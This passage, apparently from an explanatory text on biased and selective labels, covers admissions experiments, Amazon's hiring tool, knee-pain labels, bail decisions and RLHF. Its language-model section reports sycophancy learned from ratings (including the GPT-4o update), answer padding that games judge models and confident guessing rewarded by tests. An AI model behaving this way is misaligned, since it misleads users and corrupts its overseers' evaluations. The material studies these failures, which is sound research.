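For b = 1 this gives −0.67 + 1.82, or about 1.15 points in favour of men. The two terms cancel when b is about 0.37, and at b = 2.5 looking male adds 3.9 points. When the researchers ran the rewritten applications through their trained models, the measured bias matched the formula almost perfectly.

They also simulated an admissions policy that took the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. The share of women among those admitted fell steeply as b grew, and was almost zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because the model ranked less qualified men above better-qualified women.

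All of this happened without a gender field, because the embeddings already revealed gender. A model trained to predict applicants' gender from them had an AUC of 99.6%. A letter that calls the applicant "she" throughout, for example, reveals as much as the missing field would. Removing gender information would succeed only if the remaining inputs revealed nothing about gender. In the formula, π(x) would then be the same for everyone, so the added bias would shift all predictions equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

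The calculation assumes that the added bias depends only on gender. Real evaluators might, for example, mark down only women who have taken a career break, or mark women down only in certain subjects. A model could then also learn the penalty through those inputs, and 2b × 0.912 would no longer give its size.

### Bias from missing information

The baseline of −0.67 means that the model favours women by about two thirds of a point even when b = 0 and nobody has tampered with the labels.

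Isley and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the embeddings. Suppose that women in the pool have better economics grades (an invented detail) and that the embedding captures grades poorly. Files with female pronouns will then have higher true scores than their other inputs predict, and the regression will attribute the difference to the pronouns. They prove that the bias in linear models equals s·α, where s is the average change in the inputs when an application switches from female to male, and α is the list of weights. Any input that changes with the switch and has a nonzero weight contributes to the bias, whatever the reason for the weight.

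Models that also had better information about applicants' academic records showed almost no bias when trained on the true scores. This suggests that the admissions officers were not favouring women. It also means that a correspondence experiment on an algorithm can find discrimination that was not in the labels, so a designer can't tell from its result alone whether to fix the labels or the inputs.

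### Three ways of removing gender

*Orthogonalisation* transforms the inputs until they are statistically independent of gender. Any decision based on them is then also independent of gender, so women's share of places must equal their share of applicants. If women are half the applicants but 60% of the best fifth, the method reduces their share of places to 50%. Isley and colleagues add that this might count as illegal gender balancing. They rejected the method on these theoretical grounds and left it out of their experiments.

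*Redaction* removes signs of gender before the embedding is computed, for instance by replacing "he" with "they". It always passes the correspondence experiment, because the male and female versions of a file become identical once redacted. But the experiment switches only the signs that redaction hides. A model could still predict gender from the redacted files with an AUC of 81.2%, using subtler patterns in the text. A model trained on biased labels can therefore penalise women through those patterns and still show no bias in the experiment.

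*Marginalisation* computes a prediction for both versions of each file and uses a weighted average of the two. This also guarantees a score of zero, and it generally worked better than redaction in the experiments. Its weakness comes from the baseline. Suppose b = 0 and a woman's file gets 14.3 points as written and 13.6 in its male version. With equal weights, she receives about 13.95. But on average, the extra points for looking female made up for academic strengths that the embedding had missed, so removing them underrates women. The marginalised models admitted substantially fewer women and a less academically prepared class than the best method in the study.

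### Choosing inputs from the evaluators' criteria

In that best method, Isley and colleagues include only what experts consider relevant, instead of removing gender from everything in the file. With the programme's admissions staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 measures for marking applications. Of these, 335 covered academic performance, including grades in individual courses such as microeconomics. Another 39 covered the letters, 14 the essays and 8 the applicant's work history. Language models scored every application on all 396 measures. The researchers call these scores a rubric embedding and used them as inputs in place of the text embedding.

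At every value of b, models trained on the rubric had almost no bias in the correspondence experiment and admitted the most gender-balanced and best-qualified classes. The share of women in those classes stayed stable even when the labels were heavily biased.

The rubric models predicted the true scores most accurately, but they had larger errors on Y′, the label they were trained on, than the text embeddings or a model with both sets of inputs. A designer who could test only against Y′ would therefore have picked one of the worse models. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues described the same effect for arrests, where an extra input improves predictions of the proxy and worsens predictions of the target outcome. Here, the admissions officers scored applicants almost entirely on things the rubric covers, so once the rubric scores are known, the rest of the text adds little information about the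 true score but a great deal about gender, and therefore about the added bias.

The experiment is less informative about prejudice that evaluators already have, because the bias was synthetic and the researchers treated the officers' real scores as the truth. Staff from the same programme helped write the rubric, which gives it an advantage when it is judged against those scores. For example, the rubric includes the rank of an applicant's previous universities. If the officers overrate famous universities, both the rubric and the "true" scores contain that error, and comparing them cannot reveal it. The classes selected by the rubric models also had higher average grades and did better on a standardised admissions test. This gives the rubric a little more support, although grades were part of it.

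Biased labels can also distort the weights of legitimate criteria. Isley and colleagues give public service as an example. Suppose 70% of the applicants with long public service are women. Under the biased label, those applicants lose 0.7b − 0.3b = 0.4b points on average, and a model that doesn't have gender as an input can learn this as a penalty for public service. Men with long public service then lose points too. The stable share of women suggests the effect was small in this programme, but other rubrics may contain criteria more closely tied to gender.

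Building a rubric takes time and expert help, and the rubric excludes group membership even where it is useful, as it can be in predicting some medical risks. But unlike with the other remedies, people can read the list of inputs and argue about it before anyone trains a model.

### Amazon's hiring tool

The best-known case of a model trained on past hiring comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon developed software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

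By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models' ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured applicants who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, which is a form of redaction. The sources told Dastin that this did not guarantee the models wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. The AUC of 81.2% on redacted applications supports their worry. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

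The usual explanation is that the models learned from a biased history. Goodman, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Isley and colleagues suggest instead that the models may have lacked job-relevant information correlated with gender. The word "women's" could then have received a penalty in the same way that female pronouns received a bonus in the admissions data, even if the hiring decisions were fair.

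Dastin does not report whether the label was a hiring decision, a later performance rating or just presence among past applicants, so we cannot tell whether it was biased. The sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, which suggests broader problems with the data than prejudice in past decisions. The case shows that a hiring model can penalise women without anyone instructing it to, but it is weaker evidence that biased labels were the cause.

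### Patients' pain in place of the radiologist's grade

Sometimes the people being judged can supply their own label, such as a report of their pain. Doctors assess knee osteoarthritis partly from X-rays, which radiologists grade from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress and other hardships may make the same damage hurt more, or the grade may miss damage that causes pain. A model trained to predict the grade cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it learns to ignore any damage that radiologists overlook.

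In 2021 a team from Stanford, Harvard and other American universities trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain reports from their knee X-rays. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study in which patients answered questions about each knee, giving a pain score from 0 (worst) to 100. The team trained the network on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 others. During training, the network also had to predict the old label (the grade) and 18 other features that radiologists record, which steered it towards medically meaningful patterns.

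The team then asked how much of the difference in pain between groups remained among patients whose knees looked equally bad, first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's prediction. The table gives the differences in points on the pain score.

| Groups compared | No adjustment | Same grade | Same network prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
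| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network for 43%. Neither predicted an individual's pain well. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, and the grade explained 10%.

The admissions experiment suggests how the 43% could mislead. If X-rays reveal race, a network trained on pain could recognise Black patients and add their average extra pain to its predictions, whatever the cause of that pain. The team checked for this and found that the network still predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so race cannot be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it.

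Another of their experiments reduces that doubt. They trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it had little opportunity to learn that Black patients report more pain. Its predictions still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on diverse sets of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. The team concluded that a diverse training set helps a network learn what matters in underserved patients' knees. That is plausible, although some of the difference could also come from the networks recognising race.

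The choice of label could affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. In a simulated rule for surgery, replacing the grade with the network's prediction raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. The team called this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decide or whether these patients would benefit.

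Later work supports parts of the argument but does not test the network on new patients. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained similar networks on the same archive and explained 14% of the variation in pain. Of 3,668 test images with a grade of 0, 710 came from knees that patients described as painful, and their network flagged more than half of these. When Hill and colleagues set the threshold for pain at a score of 90, the network caught 62% of painful knees but also wrongly flagged 39% of the others.

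Some of the same researchers later used this archive to train models to "predict" from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, according to Dartmouth Health, the hospital system that led the work. ZME Science reports that the models were right 63% of the time for beans and 73% for beer. Knees presumably contain no such information, so the models must have used other patterns in the images. A network that predicts pain might use some of them too.

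*Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) sorted 20,030 patients at Emory, an American health system, by X-ray grade, pain, age and other illnesses. Black patients made up 39% of all patients but 54% of the group whose pain was out of proportion to the X-ray. Patients in this group tended to get knee replacements later than those in the older group with the most visible damage. One would expect this pattern if the grade misses some causes of pain in the knee, but also if the causes lie outside the knee. UNC School of Medicine, reporting outside comments on the 2021 study, also mentions psychological and social causes, including stress from systemic racism.

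Hospitals also need to have recorded pain to use it as a label. In a commentary on the 2021 study, Gichoya notes that documentation of pain is inconsistent. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues began with 33,553 Emory patients aged 40 or over who had knee osteoarthritis and a graded X-ray, and 40% had no knee pain score within 90 days of that X-ray.

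## Ratings used as labels for language models

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it first learns to do from a huge body of existing writing. This makes it fluent, but no dataset shows which answers would have served which users best. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, in which people or other programs judge the model's answers. These judgements are the labels, and they reflect the judges' preferences.

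### From comparisons to a reward

The usual label is a comparison. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, a and b, and picks one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single number r, its reward. They look for the rewards that best reproduce the raters' choices under the formula

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

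Next, developers train the language model towards high reward, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a computer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. To stop it drifting too far from where it began, developers subtract a penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as finding the model π that maximises

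E[r] − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how far π's answers have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how hard training pushes. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

### How a taste for agreement enters the reward

Let q be the quality of an answer, meaning how well it serves the user. This is the target outcome. Suppose raters respond to quality but also like answers that side with the user. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's stated view and 0 if it doesn't, and let c be the weight raters put on agreement. They then choose a over b with probability

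σ([q(a) + cA(a)] − [q(b) + cA(b)]).

With enough comparisons, the reward model matches these probabilities. Two different gaps in reward never give the same probability, so the fitted rewards must differ by exactly as much as the sums in brackets. Apart from a constant,

r = q + cA.

More comparisons pin down q + cA more exactly and do nothing to separate its two parts. An example with invented numbers shows what training then does:

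1. A user favours one of two equally good plans, and the model can agree or recommend the other.
2. With c = 0.4, raters pick the agreeing answer σ(0.4) = 60% of the time.
3. Before training the model agrees 30% of the time, which is odds of 0.43.
4. Training with β = 5 multiplies the odds by e^(5 × 0.4) = 7.4, and the model now agrees 76% of the time.
5. With β = 10, it agrees 96% of the time.

A slight bias among raters has become a strong bias in the model, even though quality was the same throughout. If the user's plan is worse by 0.3, agreement still rises from 30% to 41% at β = 5. If it is worse by 1, agreement falls to 2%. The bias therefore increases agreement only where raters see a difference in quality smaller than c, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may see no difference at all.

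Shapira and colleagues show that, when answers vary, light training raises agreement if agreeing answers have the higher reward on average. This depends on how strongly raters prefer those answers as well as how often. In ten match-ups between an agreeing answer and a correction, for example, raters might choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine and 10% of the time in the tenth. They favor the agreeing answer in nine match-ups out of ten, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative (−0.04), so light training reduces agreement.

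To see whether reward models more often favour endorsing a user's mistake or correcting it, the researchers added a mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. They scored these answers with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured the truth more often than not. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the kept answers agreed with the mistake more often on prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the others.

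Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λA from the reward when the user is wrong. In the example of the two plans, the same arithmetic gives a penalty of 0.4, which returns agreement to the original 30%. Agreement doesn't fall below that, because the method only prevents training from increasing it. The method also needs a program that reliably detects agreement, and a language model trained to get a high reward may learn to exploit that program's errors. Shapira and colleagues derived the correction mathematically and did not train a model with it.

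### What raters prefer

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to trace it to labels. They described 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of the AI company Anthropic by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used these features to predict which answer the rater had picked. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be picked, but any single feature changed the probability by at most about 6 percentage points.

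"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the endorsement usually scored lower, but it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Training a language model to score well on this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, since agreement was only one of several things it rewarded.

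*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from controlled experiments that varied whether the AI agreed with the participant. In one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot, which the researchers had set up either to endorse the person's actions or to disapprove of them. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 0.46 points higher for quality, felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those who talked to the disapproving one. Another 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which an online crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong. Across all the experiments, participants rated the agreeable answers 9–15% higher.

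These ratings would make poor labels if the developer cares about what happens to the user's relationships. But the study had no neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The 9–15% is therefore the gap between approval and disapproval, and a tactful correction might lower ratings by less.

The newest measurements, published in October 2026, suggest a smaller bias in the comparisons that developers collect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

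| User's claim | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Real users (Chatbot Arena) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in each of the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% is close to the 60% in the worked example, but much of the agreement is deserved. Users who are right should be told so, and that agreement belongs in q. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement can mislead a reward model. If most users in the data are right, the model can learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong, so the reward can be sycophantic even when c is zero. This is an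 example of a shortcut, which a later section explains.

### Paid raters and users

Developers often pay people to judge answers meant for other users, who may want different things than the raters do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that raters favor sycophantic answers more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they then share any mistake in it.

The table offers mixed support. Chatbot Arena, which collects people's votes on their own questions, has by far the largest margin for invalid moral claims. Yet over all claims, the crowdworkers, who rated as if they were the user, favoured agreement slightly more than Arena users did. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among crowdworkers. A developer who had only the crowdworkers' labels might conclude that people want candour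 when the stakes are high, and then find that users reward agreement.

These datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so they can't isolate the effect of who does the rating. Replacing paid raters with users might not bring the labels closer to the target outcome either. Users know what they like, but a stranger may judge more soberly whether a user should apologise to a friend. Strangers can also misjudge facts. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers without internet access to choose between a response that endorsed someone else's misconception and one that helpfully corrected it. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably for harder misconceptions.

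Like a preference for agreement, a rater's own state can distort their choice between answers, even if neither answer flatters anyone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit comparisons for this effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used user ratings in training an update to GPT-4o, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

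OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

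OpenAI gave no weights, but invented ones show how adding a useful signal can reverse the effect of training. Suppose the primary signal lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3 and the thumbs ratings raise it by 0.5. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the score falls by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 points. If they have 50%, it rises by 0.10, and training starts to increase flattery instead of suppressing it.

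OpenAI's test results before release looked good. Its offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of those used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with those for the old one. Such tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can improve if users enjoy flattery. The A/B test therefore had the same error as the training signal, much as a lender's held-out files have the same errors as the rest of its loan records.

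Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style. OpenAI overruled them because users in the trial liked the model, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, try some models with volunteers first, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. These accounts come from OpenAI itself, which called its explanation an early assessment. They suggest that the thumbs ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI did not report retraining the model without them to measure how much.

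Labels cannot explain all sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2, on 3,298 prompts designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The models' rates of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, without new training. The wide range suggests that developers who train on preferences can keep sycophancy low, at least on prompts like these.

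### Labels written by other models

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers also ask language models to judge answers. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, since a judge that follows explicit rules might avoid the biases of human raters. But developers sometimes use a language model to write those rules too.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but Claude wrote in the rules for social harmony that judges should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small language model under the rules for 20 such values, and again under rules that favoured the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9%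 with the first set and 36.9% with the second. It was higher with the first set for all 20 values, and the average difference had grown from 0.3 points at step 10.

The researchers picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows how a well-meant rule can become a biased label, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

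Developers also worry that judge models favour long answers, or answers that resemble the judge's own writing. The earlier derivation covers both cases if A stands for length or for that resemblance. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the reward for every extra 100 words. An answer padded with 300 useless words then beats an equally good short one 65% of the time, and the language model learns to pad. If the developer uses the same judge to test the trained model, the padding will look like an improvement. Human labels for a sample of answers can reveal the judge's bias, provided the raters don't share it.

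### Grading that rewards guessing

Labels can be accurate for every answer and still reinforce the wrong behavior. Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which is called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers grade models helps hallucination persist. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability p of guessing right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

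Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 70 correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 30 scores 70 and gives no false answers. The model that guesses scores 76 on average, with 24 false answers. A developer who chooses by score will pick the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric, and they suspect that it may also score "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts.

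Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the deduction is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and for t = 0.9 it is 9. With t = 0.75, the guessing model's score falls from 76 to 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, while the other model keeps its 70.

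The argument establishes how a test-taker should maximise its score, but not how much hallucination the scoring causes. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under both scoring schemes to measure that. In their theory, hallucination also arises in the first stage of training, even if the text contains no errors, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before post-training. They also note that post-training on human preferences has reduced some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions.

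The penalty also works as intended only if a model can estimate how likely it is to be right. A model that is 90% confident but right half the time will still answer at t = 0.75, because its confidence implies an average gain of 0.6 points, when in fact it will lose 1 point on average. That negative score exposes the overconfidence, whereas right-or-wrong grading would give the model an average of half a point. Choosing t is difficult because some errors, such as a wrong drug dose, do more damage than others, such as a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues accept that any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, but argue that stating it in the question makes the grading fair. They also concede that three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") fit a biography badly, because it can contain one small error or twenty serious ones, and a model can hedge or leave out a detail without refusing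 to answer.

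## Outcomes recorded only for some people

Unlike most of the files discussed so far, many files have no label for some people, because an earlier decision determined whether anyone could observe the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) calls such data selectively labelled. In its bail example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can miss the court date. In lending, only people who get a loan can default on it. In medicine, a doctor decides whom to test, and a patient who isn't tested gets no diagnosis.

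Write D = 1 for a person whose outcome somebody observed and D = 0 for everyone else. A model trained on the labelled cases approaches

E[Y | X, D = 1],

while the court, the lender or the hospital needs E[Y | X] for everyone it will score. A held-out test on labelled cases has the same restriction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research on credit models which found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate both accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

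### Why adjusting for recorded facts can fail

The standard adjustment gives more weight to the kinds of people whose outcomes are rarely observed. If judges release 90% of defendants without a previous arrest and 30% of those with one, each released defendant with an arrest counts 1/0.3 = 3.3 times and each of the others 1/0.9 = 1.1 times. This restores the right mix of recorded features. It gives the right answer if, among people with the same features, those released would behave like those detained. (Selection that depends only on recorded features is a form of covariate shift, which a later section covers.)

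Judges often see things that the file doesn't contain. In this invented example, 100 defendants have identical files:

1. Sixty came to the hearing with family, and 10% of them would miss court if released.
2. Forty came alone, and 40% of them would miss court.
3. If the judge released everyone, 6 + 16 = 22 would miss court.
4. The judge notices who came with family, and releases all 60 of them and 10 of the others.
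5. Of the 70 released, 6 + 4 = 10 miss court, or 14%.

Weighting cannot correct the estimate, because the files are identical and so all 70 get the same weight. The estimate stays at 14%, although the true rate is 22%.

The adjustment also fails if judges never release a certain kind of defendant. The weight would be 1/0, and there would be no recorded outcomes to apply it to. A model will still produce a prediction for these defendants, but only by extrapolating from other kinds of defendants. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often cannot deal with selective labels even when the data include every relevant factor.

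If the data may omit a relevant factor, an analyst can at least ask how strong that factor's influence would have to be to change the decision. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) develops a method for this. The method outperformed older forms of sensitivity analysis, but the test used synthetic data, in which the researchers controlled what was hidden.

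### What to put in the blanks

A designer has to decide how to handle people with no recorded outcome, and each option requires an assumption about them. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares five options for detained defendants and the legal view that each implies. One labels them all as people who would have missed court, which treats the judges' decisions to detain them as proof of risk. Another drops them from the data, which assumes that their outcomes are missing for neutral reasons. Others reweight the released defendants or copy the outcome of a similar defendant. The study does not rank the options, because the choice depends partly on how much authority past decisions should have.

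De-Arteaga and colleagues propose trusting past decisions more narrowly, by filling in a bad outcome only where experts consistently refuse a kind of case. This supplies labels where there would otherwise be none. The method fails if the experts agree because they share a prejudice rather than because they are right.

Hospitals often take the opposite course and count a patient without a test as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, call the result disparate censorship when clinicians test some groups more readily than others. Suppose two groups each have an illness rate of 20%, and clinicians test people at random, 80% of one group and 40% of the other. With an accurate test, the recorded rates are

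0.8 × 20% = 16% and 0.4 × 20% = 8%.

A model that can tell the groups apart learns to predict twice as much illness in one as in the other. If clinicians then use its scores to decide whom to test, the under-tested group gets even fewer tests.

Using only the tested patients solves the problem in this example. Testing was random within each group, so the rate among tested patients is 20% in both. But real clinicians test people with symptoms, so a model trained only on tested patients may do badly on patients unlike those tested.

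### The correction by Chang and Wiens

Chang and Wiens use everyone's records and estimate the missing diagnoses as they go:

1. Train one model on the tested patients to predict illness from their medical features.
2. Train another on all patients to predict, from the same features and the patient's group, whether a clinician ordered a test.
3. Keep the test results of tested patients. Give each untested patient the first model's estimate as a provisional label, such as 0.2.
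4. Retrain the illness model on everyone, with an added penalty if the predicted chance of illness times the predicted chance of a test fits the recorded label badly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the predictions settle.

The penalty lowers the estimates for untested patients, and lowers them most where testing was likely. This counteracts the effect of heavily tested groups having more recorded illness. Solving the equations for the two-group example shows that the predictions settle at about 32% and 30%, instead of 16% and 8%. These estimates are nearly equal, but both are far above the true 20% because the penalty makes each confirmed diagnosis count twice. A hospital could use such scores to rank patients but shouldn't read them as percentages.

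The method assumes that tests are accurate, that the recorded features are enough to predict illness, and that a patient's group affects testing but has no further effect on illness once those features are known. It also learns nothing about kinds of patients who are never tested.

Chang and Wiens measured bias as the area between the two groups' curves of true positive rate against false positive rate. In one simulated setting, clinicians tested a quarter of all patients, and tested one group twice as often although it was half as likely to be ill. Counting the untested as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657, and the correction raised it to 0.787. Training only on tested patients gave a higher AUC, 0.815, but also a higher worst-case bias, 0.083 compared with 0.060.

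The researchers also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% had received the relevant blood test, so the researchers treated the recorded diagnoses as correct and hid some of them according to simulated testing rules. In the setting they highlight, the correction reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the full labels. Three other methods had a smaller gap between Black and White patients, though one ranked patients worse than chance. In both experiments, the researchers hid labels in a way that matched the method's assumptions, so neither tests what happens when a doctor acts on information missing from the record.

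### Contraction

Courts have an advantage that a single doctor's records lack. Several judges hear similar cases, and some are more lenient than others. A defendant whom one judge detained might have gone free under another, and the outcomes of the lenient judge's defendants contain information about people whom stricter judges detain. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human judges. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

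1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose she heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants.
2. Pick a stricter judge for comparison, who also heard 1,000 cases but released 700. Of these, 80 missed court, which is 8% of his caseload.
3. Rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by the model's predicted risk.
4. Strike out the 200 with the highest risk. Together with the 100 whom the lenient judge detained, this makes 300 detained and 700 released, the same as for the stricter judge.
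5. Count how many of the remaining 700 missed court. If it was 60, the model's rate is 6% of the caseload.

The model would have released as many people as the stricter judge, with a quarter fewer missed court dates. This comparison uses only recorded outcomes, and it is valid even though the judges saw information missing from the file. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) report in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that researchers have used contraction to show that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending.

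The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases at random, so that the two caseloads are alike. Step 4 also assumes that the model would have detained the same 100 people as the lenient judge. If it would have released 40 of them, the count of 60 missed dates could be off by up to 40 in either direction, which is twice the difference between the model and the stricter judge. The method therefore works best with a very lenient judge who hears many cases. It can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than she does, and it can be used only to evaluate a finished model, not to train one.

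### Judges as an instrument

Chen and colleagues use the same variation between judges to train a model. They treat the assigned judge Z as an instrument, which is something that shifts a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Judges must differ in how readily they release people, the assignment must be unrelated to anything about the defendant beyond the recorded features, and a judge may affect the recorded outcome only by releasing or detaining. Under a further condition, the true risk is then

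P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

With two judges, the formula divides the difference in missed court dates by the difference in releases. Suppose both judges see defendants with identical files. The strict judge releases 50 of every 100, and 5 of those 50 miss court. The lenient judge releases 80 of every 100, and 11 of those 80 miss court. The lenient judge releases 30 more people, and 6 more miss court, so the formula gives 6/30 = 20%.

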